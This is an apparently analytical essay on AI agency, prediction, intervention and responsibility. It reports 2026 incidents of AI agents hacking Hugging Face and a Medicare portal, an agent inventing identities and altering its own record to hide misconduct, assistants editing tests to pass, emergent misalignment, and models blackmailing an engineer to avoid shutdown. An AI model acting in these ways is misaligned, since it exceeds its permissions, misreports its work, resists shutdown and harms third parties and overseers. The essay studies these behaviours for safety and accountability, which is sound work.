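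Researchers could in principle test whether the refusal depended on its stated reason by restarting the run from just before the refusal a few hundred times, with different random seeds. If the agent nearly always declined, but joined in when they removed the signs of malicious activity, the refusal depended on recognising those signs. If it declined about one time in fifty with or without those signs, the author would probably be right. This test would be difficult to run on the internal model that ran about 95 percent of the agents, because OpenAI has deactivated it and closed it to research.

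The author also argues that a person has to overcome something to follow a bad order, while these systems have nothing to overcome. One agent had promised to run an experiment that would probably ruin its own result, then tried to put it off by two hours. Under pressure from another agent, it wrote that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining budget but that fairness told it to go ahead, and it decided to keep its promise. These words are weak evidence of conflicting aims, since models learn from human writing how reluctant people talk. The attempt to delay is somewhat better evidence.

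But even a refusal on principle would be a poor sign that a system's goals are separate from its makers'. OpenAI presumably wants its models to avoid malicious activity and trains them to do so. If so, the agent that refused was doing what its makers wanted, and the 700 that attacked Hugging Face were not. Under the refusal test, the agent that had best absorbed its makers' values would count as the most independent. That agent might still hold those values as its own, as the girl does with her promises. But we would have to look for evidence of separate goals in the agents that joined the attack.

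### Three sources for an unwanted result

The simplest explanation for an unwanted result is that the system pursued its assigned goal in a way nobody foresaw. Anadolu, a news agency, mentions a case outside the laboratory in which an Australian man reportedly asked an AI agent to get him into a full Pilates class, and it hacked the booking system and cancelled another customer's reservation. The security expert Bruce Schneier compares such systems to a genie that grants a wish in a way nobody wanted. The Pilates agent was plainly pursuing the man's goal, though by a method he hadn't chosen.

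Another possibility is that training instilled a goal that nobody intended. To establish this, somebody has to show that training favoured the goal and that the system pursues it when its instructions don't call for it. The program that ran past the coin is a fairly good small-scale example.

There is good evidence that training contributed to the goals of OpenAI's agents. In May, while OpenAI was training them, some exchanged messages and looked for ways onto the internet. NASCUS's *The Inside Story on Why OpenAI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026) explains that when a model solved a task after using a message board, training made it more likely to use one again. The models also became more likely to probe their surroundings for weaknesses as training went on. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI itself found that training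 sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. OpenAI wiped the first message board without realising what it was for, and the agents built another in July.

This evidence bears on the claim in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (thezvi, 2026) that the AIs were doing things "we didn't train them to do". Training seems to have taught them some of this behaviour, though nobody intended it to.

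It is less certain that training gave them a *goal*. Probing for weaknesses could be a habit that training had strengthened. But the agents tried several different ways of fooling the scorer and changed course when one failed, as we would expect if they were aiming to pass. They also continued when their instructions ruled out those methods. I suspect that their interest in getting a pass came partly from the task itself, and that training had made it strong enough to override the rest of the instructions. Testing this would require comparing the model at different stages of training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has urged investigators to ask such questions after serious incidents, but METR's own inquiry did not cover them.

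The remaining possibility is a goal with no source in data, reward or instruction. I know of no demonstrated case, and one would be very hard to demonstrate because somebody would have to rule out everything the model had read. Claude's supposed secret goal of making paperclips shows how easily a strange goal can come from a story. Chance could also play a part. If two goals score equally well in training, the random starting weights might determine which one a network ends up with. No person would have chosen between them, but that doesn't obviously make the goal more the system's own than if its makers had taught it.

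People's goals have outside sources too. If having goals of one's own required goals with no outside source, neither the woman in the capsule nor the people who built the AI system would have any.

The test-editing assistant probably belongs with the Pilates booking. The user told it to make the tests pass, and it did so in a way the user hadn't thought to forbid. But if its training rewarded passing tests, it might aim for a pass even when nobody asks for one. To find out, a developer could ask it only whether the program is correct and tell it not to change any files. If it leaves the tests alone and reports that the program is faulty, it probably took the user's original request too literally. If it edits the tests anyway, and keeps finding other ways to get a pass when the developer blocks the first one, it has a goal that neither the developer nor its makers gave it on purpose.

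## Choosing the level from which to predict it

A developer about to install a new version of the coding assistant may not mind whose goals it has if she knows whether it will edit her tests. She could predict that by finding out what its makers trained it to do, looking at how smaller versions behaved, having somebody examine the network, or working out what an assistant with its character and aims would do. These are predictions from different levels of description, and some take far less work than others. Krakauer and colleagues observe that engineers build bridges without quantum mechanics, and that economists can predict recessions from unemployment and interest rates without tracking every individual.

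Her choice also bears on whether the assistant is separate from its makers. If she can predict its behaviour as well from their intentions as from anything else, she gains nothing by describing it as an agent in its own right.

### What the makers intended

Predicting from the makers' intentions is a case of Dennett's design stance. It takes little more than reading the documentation, and it usually works. A chatbot asked to translate a letter into French nearly always does so, because its makers trained it to do what people ask.

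In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models, relied on this kind of prediction when it had agents try to break into simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that nobody had told the agents not to trick people. With earlier models, it wasn't clear that this instruction was necessary, since their makers had trained them to behave well. AISI found no activity outside the limits of the test in 112 of the 122 runs. In the other ten, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet, and some of it targeted real people.

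The makers' intentions are a poor guide to how a system will behave in situations the makers never considered. They are also a better guide to what a system will try to achieve than to how it will go about it, as the Pilates booking showed. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell whom Anadolu interviewed, cautions against treating every such case as "rogue AI". When a prediction from intentions fails, the developer needs another way to predict the system, but the failure doesn't show that the system is a separate agent.

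### What smaller models did

Makers often forecast how a large model will perform by training several small ones and extending the curve of their results. This works well for the model's average error in predicting the next token. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) cites curves that hold across a more than ten-million-fold range of scale.

But few users care about a model's average error. They want to know whether it can do a particular task, such as addition, and the curves can mislead them about that. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights got less than 1 percent of three-digit additions right. The version with 13 billion weights got 8 percent right, and the one with 175 billion got 80 percent. Anyone extrapolating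 from the small versions would have predicted that the largest one couldn't add.

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. This differs from Bedau's weak emergence, which has nothing to do with size. In one of Wei and colleagues' dozens of examples, GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even at its largest size. Its makers suggested that its design or training objective might be the reason, but Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, later beat chance without the changes they had proposed.

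### How a steady gain can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argue that many of these jumps come from the scoring. The usual test of addition gives no credit unless every digit is right. If a model has probability *p* of getting each digit right, and the answer has *L* digits, then

probability of a correct answer ≈ *p*ᴸ

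Suppose that there are five models, each larger than the last, and that each one is 20 percentage points better at getting a single digit right. For four-digit answers, the formula gives these results:

| Model | Each digit right | Whole answer right | Wrong digits per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 0.05% | 3.4 |
| B | 35% | 1.5% | 2.6 |
| C | 55% | 9% | 1.8 |
| D | 75% | 32% | 1.0 |
| E | 95% | 81% | 0.2 |

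The number of wrong digits falls by 0.8 at every step. The share of correct answers hardly moves at first, then rises by nearly 50 points at the last step. If nobody had built model D, the share would go from 1.5 to 9 to 81 percent. That is close to the figures for GPT-3, which had no version between 13 and 175 billion weights. Model A gets about one answer in 2,000 right, so on a test of 100 questions it would almost certainly score zero and seem to have no ability.

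The formula assumes that a mistake in one digit doesn't affect the others. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't true, but their experiments fit the formula fairly well. They had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. When they used more questions, they found that even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that over 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

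Wei and colleagues had already noted in 2022 that such scoring can disguise gradual progress, but they thought this was at best an incomplete explanation, partly because it did not help anyone predict the model size at which a jump would come. Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), compared models by their next-token error instead of their size. They scored models on two large collections of exam questions by the probability each model gave to the correct answer, which can change gradually. Performance still improved only once the error had fallen below a certain level.

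If Du and colleagues are right, a maker could use small models to forecast a planned model's error and check whether it will cross that level. But somebody has to train a model that crosses the level to find out where it is. The link between error and ability can also break down completely on material unlike the training text, according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey of the dispute.

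Berti and colleagues find that smoother scoring removes some jumps and leaves others. A smooth average can also hide a jump in each model, because when researchers train the same design from several random starting points, some of the resulting models may have an ability that the rest lack. The average can also stay flat if models get better at hard questions but worse at easier ones as they grow. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time, which all-or-nothing scoring could not have caused. In October 2026, van Duijn and colleagues still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

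A forecaster can use Schaeffer and colleagues' result before the dispute is settled. She can measure partial success in small models, extend that curve to larger ones, and then convert the forecast into a rate of fully correct answers. The conversion matters because a partly correct answer may be useless, as a total with only three of its four digits right would be to an accountant. As Havlík points out, choosing a score also means deciding what counts as mastering the task.

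The same arithmetic applies to long tasks. An assistant that gets each of 50 steps right 95 percent of the time will finish about 8 percent of its tasks without a mistake. At 99 percent per step, it will finish about 60 percent. These figures are too low for real assistants, which can notice and correct some of their mistakes. Still, a small gain in reliability could look to users like a new ability.

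Only a company that trains models can afford to train a series of them to make a forecast. Everyone else has to compare the versions on sale, which differ in many ways besides size. Wei and colleagues mention 14 tasks on which a version of PaLM with 62 billion weights beat chance but two larger models from other families did not, possibly because PaLM had better training data.

### A character that spread from code to everything else

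Results from smaller models also did little to predict a stranger finding. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 coding tasks. In each, a user asked for ordinary help, and the reply was code with a security hole and no comment or warning. The researchers expected the model to write insecure code, and it did so more than 80 percent of the time on new tasks.

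They then asked it questions that had nothing to do with code. It suggested that a bored user look through the medicine cabinet for expired drugs to take, and that a user who had had enough of her husband hire a hitman. It also said that AI should enslave humans. On a chosen set of such questions, 20 percent of its answers were harmful in this way, compared with none of the original model's. The figure was about 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1. Betley and colleagues, who first reported the effect in February 2025, call it *emergent misalignment*.

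GPT-4o itself scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fitted human values. The researchers discarded answers that made little sense and counted any others scoring under 30 as misaligned. Since they had selected the questions, 20 percent isn't the rate an ordinary user would see.

They also trained three kinds of model for comparison:

- models trained in a very similar way on secure code
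- models trained to stop refusing harmful requests
- models trained on the same insecure code, but with users who asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security

None of these showed similar behaviour. The last comparison is the most informative, because the code was identical and only the reason for writing it had changed. Betley and colleagues suggest that the behaviour depends on the intent the assistant seems to have in the training examples.

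The persona is a better basis for prediction than the topic of the training data. Someone who predicted from the topic would have expected bad code and perhaps bad advice about computers, but nothing about marriage. A programmer who slips security holes into the work of people who trust him is probably malicious, and a malicious person gives bad advice on other subjects too. Writing the same code for a security class isn't malicious, so the effect should disappear when the user asks for the holes, and it does. This fits the view of Marks and colleagues that training selects a character for the model to play.

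The persona explanation also fits results from other training data. Researchers produced misalignment rates of up to 40 percent by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Betley and colleagues trained a model only on number sequences generated by a copy of GPT-4o that they had told to be evil. They removed that instruction from the training data, but the sequences often included numbers with negative associations, such as 666. The new model gave misaligned answers when the questions resembled its training data.

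The idea of a malicious programmer leaves several facts hard to explain. Models trained on insecure code still refused most openly harmful requests, which a malicious character would presumably accept. The rate of harmful answers also rose when the researchers asked for answers in the form of code, though a person's character doesn't usually depend on the format of their answers. And the idea gives no reason to expect a rate of 20 percent instead of 2 or 90. Betley and colleagues describe the harmful behaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal, so it would be wrong to conclude that the model had acquired a plan to enslave anyone.

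The explanation also came after the result. In the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the researchers say that, as far as they know, nobody had predicted this type of behaviour. When they gave the same training to GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, they found almost none of it. Other researchers, using different data, later found some misalignment in models with as few as half a billion weights, so someone who already suspected the problem might have found early signs of it in a small model.

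Predicting from a persona takes only a description of the character and ordinary knowledge of people, which also makes it easy to think of a character that fits a result that is already known. A fair test would be to write down, before training, which subjects the change should reach and which changes to the data should prevent it.

### What happens inside the network

Later studies found patterns inside models that correspond to the change of character. Betley and colleagues describe a study in which training on insecure code strengthened a "toxic persona" feature, which then became active on questions unrelated to code. Other researchers increased or reduced the misalignment by adding a pattern to the model's activations or subtracting it. A company could therefore check for such a pattern before releasing a model, which could be especially useful for detecting behaviour too rare to show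 up in a few thousand test answers.

However, these researchers knew what to look for because others had already seen the harmful answers. Anyone could study the weights of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, one of the models that shows the effect, but nobody is known to have predicted the effect by doing so.

This is also the most demanding way to predict. It requires access to the weights, which OpenAI does not publish for GPT-4o, and a lot of expert work on a single behaviour. But it can reveal a change that no one has thought to ask about. Deriving the next reply exactly from the weights, without any shortcut, means carrying out every calculation that the model would, so it is no easier than running the model.

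The insecure-code experiment allows a direct comparison of the ways of predicting, by asking what each would have suggested before anyone questioned the trained model:

| Basis for the forecast | Likely forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' intentions | Insecure code from an otherwise normal assistant | Right about the code, wrong about the assistant |
| A smaller model with the same training | Almost no harmful answers | Wrong for GPT-4o and further out for GPT-4.1 |
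| Features inside the network | Harmful answers, if somebody had known which feature to check | Nobody knew until afterwards |
| The persona in the training examples | Harmful answers on many subjects, at an unknown rate | Right about the spread, but nobody had made the forecast |

In this case we can predict more of what the model does from its persona than from the intentions of the people who trained it. To that extent we can treat the model as separate from them when explaining its behavior, even though they wrote or chose every example it learned from.

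### What its goals predict

A persona helps predict the style and spread of a system's behaviour. For a long task with obstacles, asking what the system is trying to achieve usually works better. AISI's runs in July 2026 show the extent to which this is true.

AISI ran two simulated networks with seven models. Each agent had to solve a security problem, such as finding a protected piece of data. To measure what the models could do, AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer, and when somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real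 harm.

AISI concludes that the agent did all this to complete the task. That goal explains why it kept looking for another way when the obvious one failed. It may also explain why none of the agents tried to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's own systems.

But every agent had such a goal, and most of them stayed within the limits of the test. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs:

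| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who knew the goal could have predicted that Mythos 5 would be persistent, but not in which runs it would go too far. The best available prediction is that it would do so in about one run in five. Similarly, an insurer can't say which drivers will crash this year but can estimate how many will, which is enough to set a price.

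The details of the situation can improve the estimate. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe there was no solution within the rules. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, as they may have done in the attack on Hugging Face. That can't be the whole explanation, because in some runs the agent went beyond the rules even though it had what it needed to solve the problem within them.

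The one-in-five figure is also less reliable than it looks. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for using accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. The nine runs were therefore not independent, which makes them weaker evidence for the rate than nine separate incidents would be. The clean record of the other five models isn't very reassuring either. If they had equal shares of the 44 runs, each had about nine, and a model that misbehaves in a fifth of its runs would still behave well in all nine about 13 percent of the time.

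The figures also do not carry over to ordinary use, where the filters are on and the tasks are different. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. According to AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

Establishing what goal an AI system has takes a series of experiments, but predicting its behavior from that goal then takes almost no further effort. A goal that predicts its behavior in a hundred coding sessions may not do so in a different kind of work.

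### What only a run can show

Some of what a model does is weakly emergent, so we can discover it only by running the model. In practice this applies above all to how often a model does something. Betley and colleagues had to train GPT-4o and ask it questions to get the figure of 20 percent, which no document, trend or description of a character would have given them.

The developer with the new coding assistant can do the same, and she has an advantage over someone trying to predict a person because she can start the same weights from the same point as many times as she likes and change one thing at a time. Her trials can still miss rare behavior. If the assistant edits tests in one session out of a thousand, she has about a three in four chance of not seeing it in 300 trial sessions, but it will happen about a thousand times if a million users run one session each.

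The higher levels help her decide which trials to run. If the assistant may be aiming for a passing report, she should include tasks that it can't complete honestly, such as a test that contradicts the specification. If its persona may have changed, she should also ask about things other than code. She can use what its makers intended to judge which results would be worth reporting to them.

Running a system to find out what it does can itself cause harm. AISI's agents contacted real people during an exercise meant to discover what such agents could do, and AISI had no monitoring designed to catch this as it happened. The developer should therefore run her trial sessions in a copy of her project, without the passwords or network access that would let a mistake affect anyone else.

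## Choosing where to intervene and who answers for the result

Suppose the developer's trial sessions show that the assistant edits tests about once in twenty sessions. She can tell it not to, lock the test files, or report the problem to its makers, who can retrain the model or alter the network's internal activity as it runs. The level that best predicts a behaviour isn't always the best level for changing it. For example, a doctor may predict a man's drinking from the state of his marriage but treat it with medication.

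When we want to change what someone does, we usually start by talking to them. List observes that giving people information and motives usually influences them more effectively than acting directly on their brains. This fits Campbell's view that the control variables for human action are psychological states.

The claim depends on two facts about people. Nobody can read or alter a brain precisely enough to change one decision, and most adults respond to reasons. The first fact has no parallel in AI systems, because their makers can change any number in the network or retrain it. Somebody has to find out for each system whether it responds to reasons.

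| What somebody changes | Who can change it | Does it depend on the system's cooperation? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and rewards | The makers, and customers whom they allow to train a model further | No, but the effect may not extend to new situations |
| Activations while the model runs | Anyone who runs the model and has its weights | No |
| Character and instructions | The makers through training, and users through what they write | Yes |
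| Permissions and deployment | Whoever runs the system | No |

### Retraining a model

Retraining can work quickly. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) took a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had become broadly malicious after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and trained it further on secure code. After 35 small steps, which used at most about 200 examples, its misalignment score had fallen to 0.1 percent, all of it from a single ambiguous answer.

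Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5 percent, even though the original fault was in code. Health advice is unlikely to teach a model to write secure code, so it probably restored the assistant's usual character. The model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. When the researchers tested a wider range of misbehaviour, some of it had not returned to its original level after 180 steps. They warn that other faults may be harder to undo.

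Makers can also try to keep bad examples out of the training data. When good and bad examples were mixed, mild misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health advice was subtly wrong. With code, it appeared only once three quarters of the examples were bad.

The wrong reward can do similar damage. Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini for incorrect answers in narrow fields, and it also became malicious on other subjects. It sometimes adopted what it called a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning. Because a reward carries so little information, the researchers suspect that training drew on something already present in the model.

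Another of their experiments bears more directly on the test-editing assistant. Models they trained to cheat on real coding problems became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage human oversight, though not malicious in general. If the assistant's makers rewarded passing tests without checking how the assistant passed them, they have a reason to correct the reward even if no customer complains about the tests.

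### Changing the activations

A company can also leave the weights alone and alter the activations while the model runs. Researchers at Anthropic published a method for this in 2025, called *persona vectors*. It starts from a description of a trait in ordinary language. An automatic procedure has the model produce some answers that show the trait and some that don't, and then calculates

v = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

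While the model runs, software replaces its activations h with h + αv. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α weakens it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents this as a possible remedy when further training accidentally changes a model's character.

Wang and colleagues found such patterns without describing a trait first. They compared the activity of 2.1 million features before and after the bad training, and picked out 1,000 that had become more active. Then they added each of these to the original GPT-4o's activations. The "toxic persona" feature, which is normally most active on speech by morally questionable characters, had the strongest effect. Adding it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain, and subtracting it made the misaligned models less malicious.

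The researchers had to limit how strongly they steered the model, because too much steering makes a model incoherent. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas a sarcasm feature could cause factual errors. Turning down one feature would therefore not remove every kind of bad behaviour.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to the assistant's character as a whole. They subtracted the model's average activations when it played other roles from its average activations when it answered as its usual self. A model's position along this direction shows how far it has moved from its usual character. In the one model whose pre-trained version they could examine, much the same direction existed before any training as an assistant, and it favoured helpful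 human types such as consultants and coaches.

The models stayed close to their usual character when users asked for help with code and practical tasks, but drifted from it when users were in emotional distress or pressed them about their own workings. In one simulated conversation, Llama 3.3 70B drifted so far that it encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts. Lu and colleagues reduced such behaviour by capping the activations, pushing them back only when they left the normal range. They report that this did not make the models less capable.

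Capping would probably not help the developer. If a model stays in its usual character while coding, it is likely to be in that character when it edits tests, so the cap would not change what it does.

These experiments count against part of the claim about reasons and neurons, because simple arithmetic on these models' activations changes their behaviour systematically. The higher level still helps researchers find where to intervene. Lu and colleagues, for example, found their direction by asking models to play characters.

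### Teaching a model the reasons

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced the list of principles for its model Claude with a much fuller document, which it calls a constitution. Anthropic says that to use good judgement in new situations, models need to understand why people want them to behave in certain ways. It hopes Claude will agree with the reasoning, and compares its approach to trusting experienced professionals instead of giving them rigid checklists. It has kept a few absolute prohibitions, such as the one on meaningful help with a bioweapons attack (Fortune, 2026).

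Anthropic's constitution gives Claude reasons, as one might to influence an agent, but those reasons reach the model mainly through training. Claude uses the constitution to write example conversations and rank possible answers, and Anthropic can train later versions on the results. Training adjusts a model's weights to favour the approved answers whether or not the model would have accepted the argument, whereas a person who reads an argument can reject it. The process is therefore more like an upbringing than a discussion, although Anthropic did ask earlier versions of Claude for comments while writing the constitution.

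Teaching a model the reasons for good behavior seems to help. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude models in fictional dilemmas, such as one where a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved badly 22 percent of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced this only to 15 percent. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

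In another set of examples, quite unlike the test, a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. About 3 million tokens of these examples brought the rate down to roughly 1 percent, while the same result had taken 85 million tokens of dilemmas that imitated the test. The model apparently applied what it had learned from advising other people to its own conduct.

Training that imitates the test too closely has another drawback. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas that imitated the test, and the model almost never resorted to blackmail in the test itself. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those dilemmas.

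The answers that gave reasons may also have been better in other ways, so comparing them with answers that gave none doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons. For the advice examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, and without that step the rate of bad behaviour was 19 percent. Anthropic also designed the tests it used on its own models. In another experiment, documents about the constitution, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, which is still high.

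Researchers at Anthropic found a similar pattern in two openly available Qwen models. They taught each model a written specification of how it should behave and then trained it on examples of good behaviour. The rate of misbehaviour fell from 68 to 5 percent in one model and from 54 to 7 percent in the other. Neither step alone reduced the rate nearly as much.

The developer can give the assistant reasons only in her instructions, but she can check whether it acts on them. She might write that the test files must stay as they are because a client relies on the full set of tests. An assistant that acts on this reason should also leave alone a settings file that controls which tests run, even though she never mentioned it. It should still be willing to edit a scratch copy of a test. If it leaves the test files alone but switches off the failing tests in the settings, it is following her instruction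 without acting on the reason she gave.

### When instructions did not hold

Some systems in 2026 went well beyond what people had told them to do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had explicit instructions to use one weakness and no other. In June, another of OpenAI's agents broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) explains that somebody had asked the agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from a different health agency, the agent hacked into the portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

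In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour in internal tests than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back.

According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI had also made the model less prone to what it calls "model laziness", in which a model stops before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

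Jain's difficulty makes sense if an instruction is only one of the things that influence what a system does. Training a system to be more persistent may make it pursue the task harder without making it more likely to stay within its limits. A refused permission, like a broken link, can be an obstacle to finishing the task. OpenAI may find a better balance, but it may have to do so again each time it makes its models more persistent.

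### Limits that do not depend on cooperation

Character and instructions are enough when mistakes are easy to undo and the task resembles ones the system has handled well. If the system ignores a request for short comments in one session out of a thousand, hardly anyone will mind. If it sends customers' records to strangers at the same rate, a firm that runs 50,000 sessions a year should expect fifty leaks.

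In its constitution, Anthropic says firm rules can be better than judgement when errors could be severe, when judgement may be unreliable, or when people could exploit the lack of a firm commitment. These are good reasons, but a rule in the constitution still works only through the model's training, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not live up to the document. In these cases, whoever runs the system should also set limits that hold whatever its character is. For example, giving the assistant's account read-only access to the test files prevents it from editing them even if it has misunderstood every instruction.

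Limits can also prevent useful work. An assistant without internet access, for example, can't look up documentation. Limits can have gaps too, as OpenAI found when one of its agents got around its network restrictions. And they protect only what the developer thought to restrict. If an assistant aims at a passing report and can't reach the test files, it might find another way to fake the report. Although a restriction works whatever the assistant's aims are, the developer needs some idea of those aims to decide what to restrict.

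An opinion piece in NDTV Profit suggests giving AI more freedom in low-stakes tasks whose results people can reverse, and less where rights, livelihoods or safety are at stake. It adds that people may have the authority to intervene but be unable to use it. A trading program, for example, may lose a fortune before anyone with the authority to stop it notices.

### The responsibility gap

When a limit fails, or nobody has set one, someone may have to answer for the harm. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a *responsibility gap*. In outline, his argument is:

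1. It is fair to blame people for what a machine does only if they could predict and control it.
2. The makers of a learning machine can't predict or control what it will do once it has learned.
3. So it is not fair to blame the makers for what it does.

If nobody else can predict or control the machine either, there may be nobody whom it is fair to blame.

The second premise is often true of a particular act but false of that kind of act. AISI could not have said which of Mythos 5's runs would go too far, but its results suggest that about one in five would. Similarly, a man whose dog has bitten two postmen can't predict when it will bite again, but we still blame him for leaving the gate open. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra and it had exceeded its permissions in somebody's office, the company could not have claimed that it was unaware of the risk, because its own tests had revealed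 the tendency.

The first premise is also too strong, since we blame people for starting things they know they can't control. The remaining gap is harm of a kind that reasonable testing would not have revealed. A company that trained a model on insecure code in 2024 might fairly have said it never expected the model to give advice about hitmen, but a company that did the same today could not fairly say so.

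Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, argued in 2006 that the makers' intentions remain in the artefacts they design. She concluded that a computer system has moral importance but is not a moral agent, because it never acts apart from human intentions. Her view has the same weakness as Samuel's, because a system can frustrate the intentions that went into it. Johnson could answer that the makers still intended to build and sell a system of this sort. That is a good reason to hold them responsible, but it would be just as good if the system were a separate agent, because it concerns what the makers did.

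Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that we should understand such cases as collaborations between humans and machines. List quotes his view that the humans "initiate, supervise, and manage the agency of their robotic collaborators". This description fits a user who asks for passing tests and then accepts the edited files without reading them. List replies that a system may still make its own choices after somebody starts it. He imagines a military drone that watches a coastline for a long time and responds to threats that nobody defined in advance. Calling this a collaboration seems a stretch when nobody is watching the drone, but somebody still decided to leave it unattended.

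Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders separated accountability from responsibility in 2004. An agent is *accountable* for a good or harmful act if it is the source of that act. To be *responsible*, it must also deserve praise or blame, which requires more mental capacity. Their example is a rescue dog, which may save a child's life while treating the search as a game. An AI system could likewise be a moral agent without free will or mental states, and people could correct, disconnect or delete it without blaming it.

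List thinks that great apes plausibly have free will, in his sense of choosing and controlling their actions. But moral responsibility also requires the ability to think about right and wrong, which animals largely lack. An AI system could therefore make genuine choices without deserving blame for them.

Floridi and Sanders's distinction lets an investigator write that an agent broke into a server without implying who is to blame. But calling the agent "accountable" is confusing, because the word ordinarily means having to answer to somebody. OpenAI has deactivated the model that ran most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident, but switching off a model does not compensate anyone.

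### Companies as separate agents

The worry in Social Europe that calling AI systems agents would excuse the people behind them rests on the assumption that if one party is responsible, nobody else is.

Companies, which List and Pettit count as group agents, show that treating something as an agent need not excuse the people behind it. List cites the philosopher Kendy Hess, who argues that companies act freely, rather than as puppets of outside forces, and are morally responsible for what they do. If a company poisons a river, a court may fine the company and also convict the manager who gave the order. The manager can't defend himself by pointing out that the company is an agent too.

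However, companies also show that the law can use a separate agent to protect the people behind it. When a company can't pay its debts, its shareholders usually lose only what they invested. Lawmakers chose that rule partly to encourage investment, and it doesn't follow from the company being an agent. A company can also own property that can be used to pay its victims. If a law made an AI system alone liable for the harm it caused, and the system owned no property, its victims would receive no compensation.

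### "Responsibility laundering"

Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, written by a bioethicist, uses the phrase "responsibility laundering" for people's attempts to escape blame by saying that the agent did it. It describes the case of Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the programming library Matplotlib. After he rejected a contribution from an AI agent, the agent researched him and published a personal attack on him on its blog. The person responsible for the agent later contacted Shambaugh anonymously and told him that it had acted on its own with little oversight.

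The author argues that legal personhood for AI would make this excuse official. The agent can't repair the damage or bear a punishment, so the harm would be "everyone's problem but nobody's fault". That is a serious objection to making an AI system liable in place of people. In Shambaugh's case, though, the agent's owner avoided answering for it simply by being anonymous, even though the agent had no legal personhood.

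The article's practical proposals address that problem better. Each agent would have a publicly named person who authorised it and remains answerable even when it exceeds its permissions. Instead of letting the agent "use email", that person would specify which messages it may send, to whom and for what purpose. They could also switch it off at any time. Under this scheme, Shambaugh would have known from the start whom to complain to.

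### OpenAI's evidence in Australia

OpenAI did not blame its agent for the Medicare breach when it appeared before an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised at the start and said, "We should have handled our responsibilities better."

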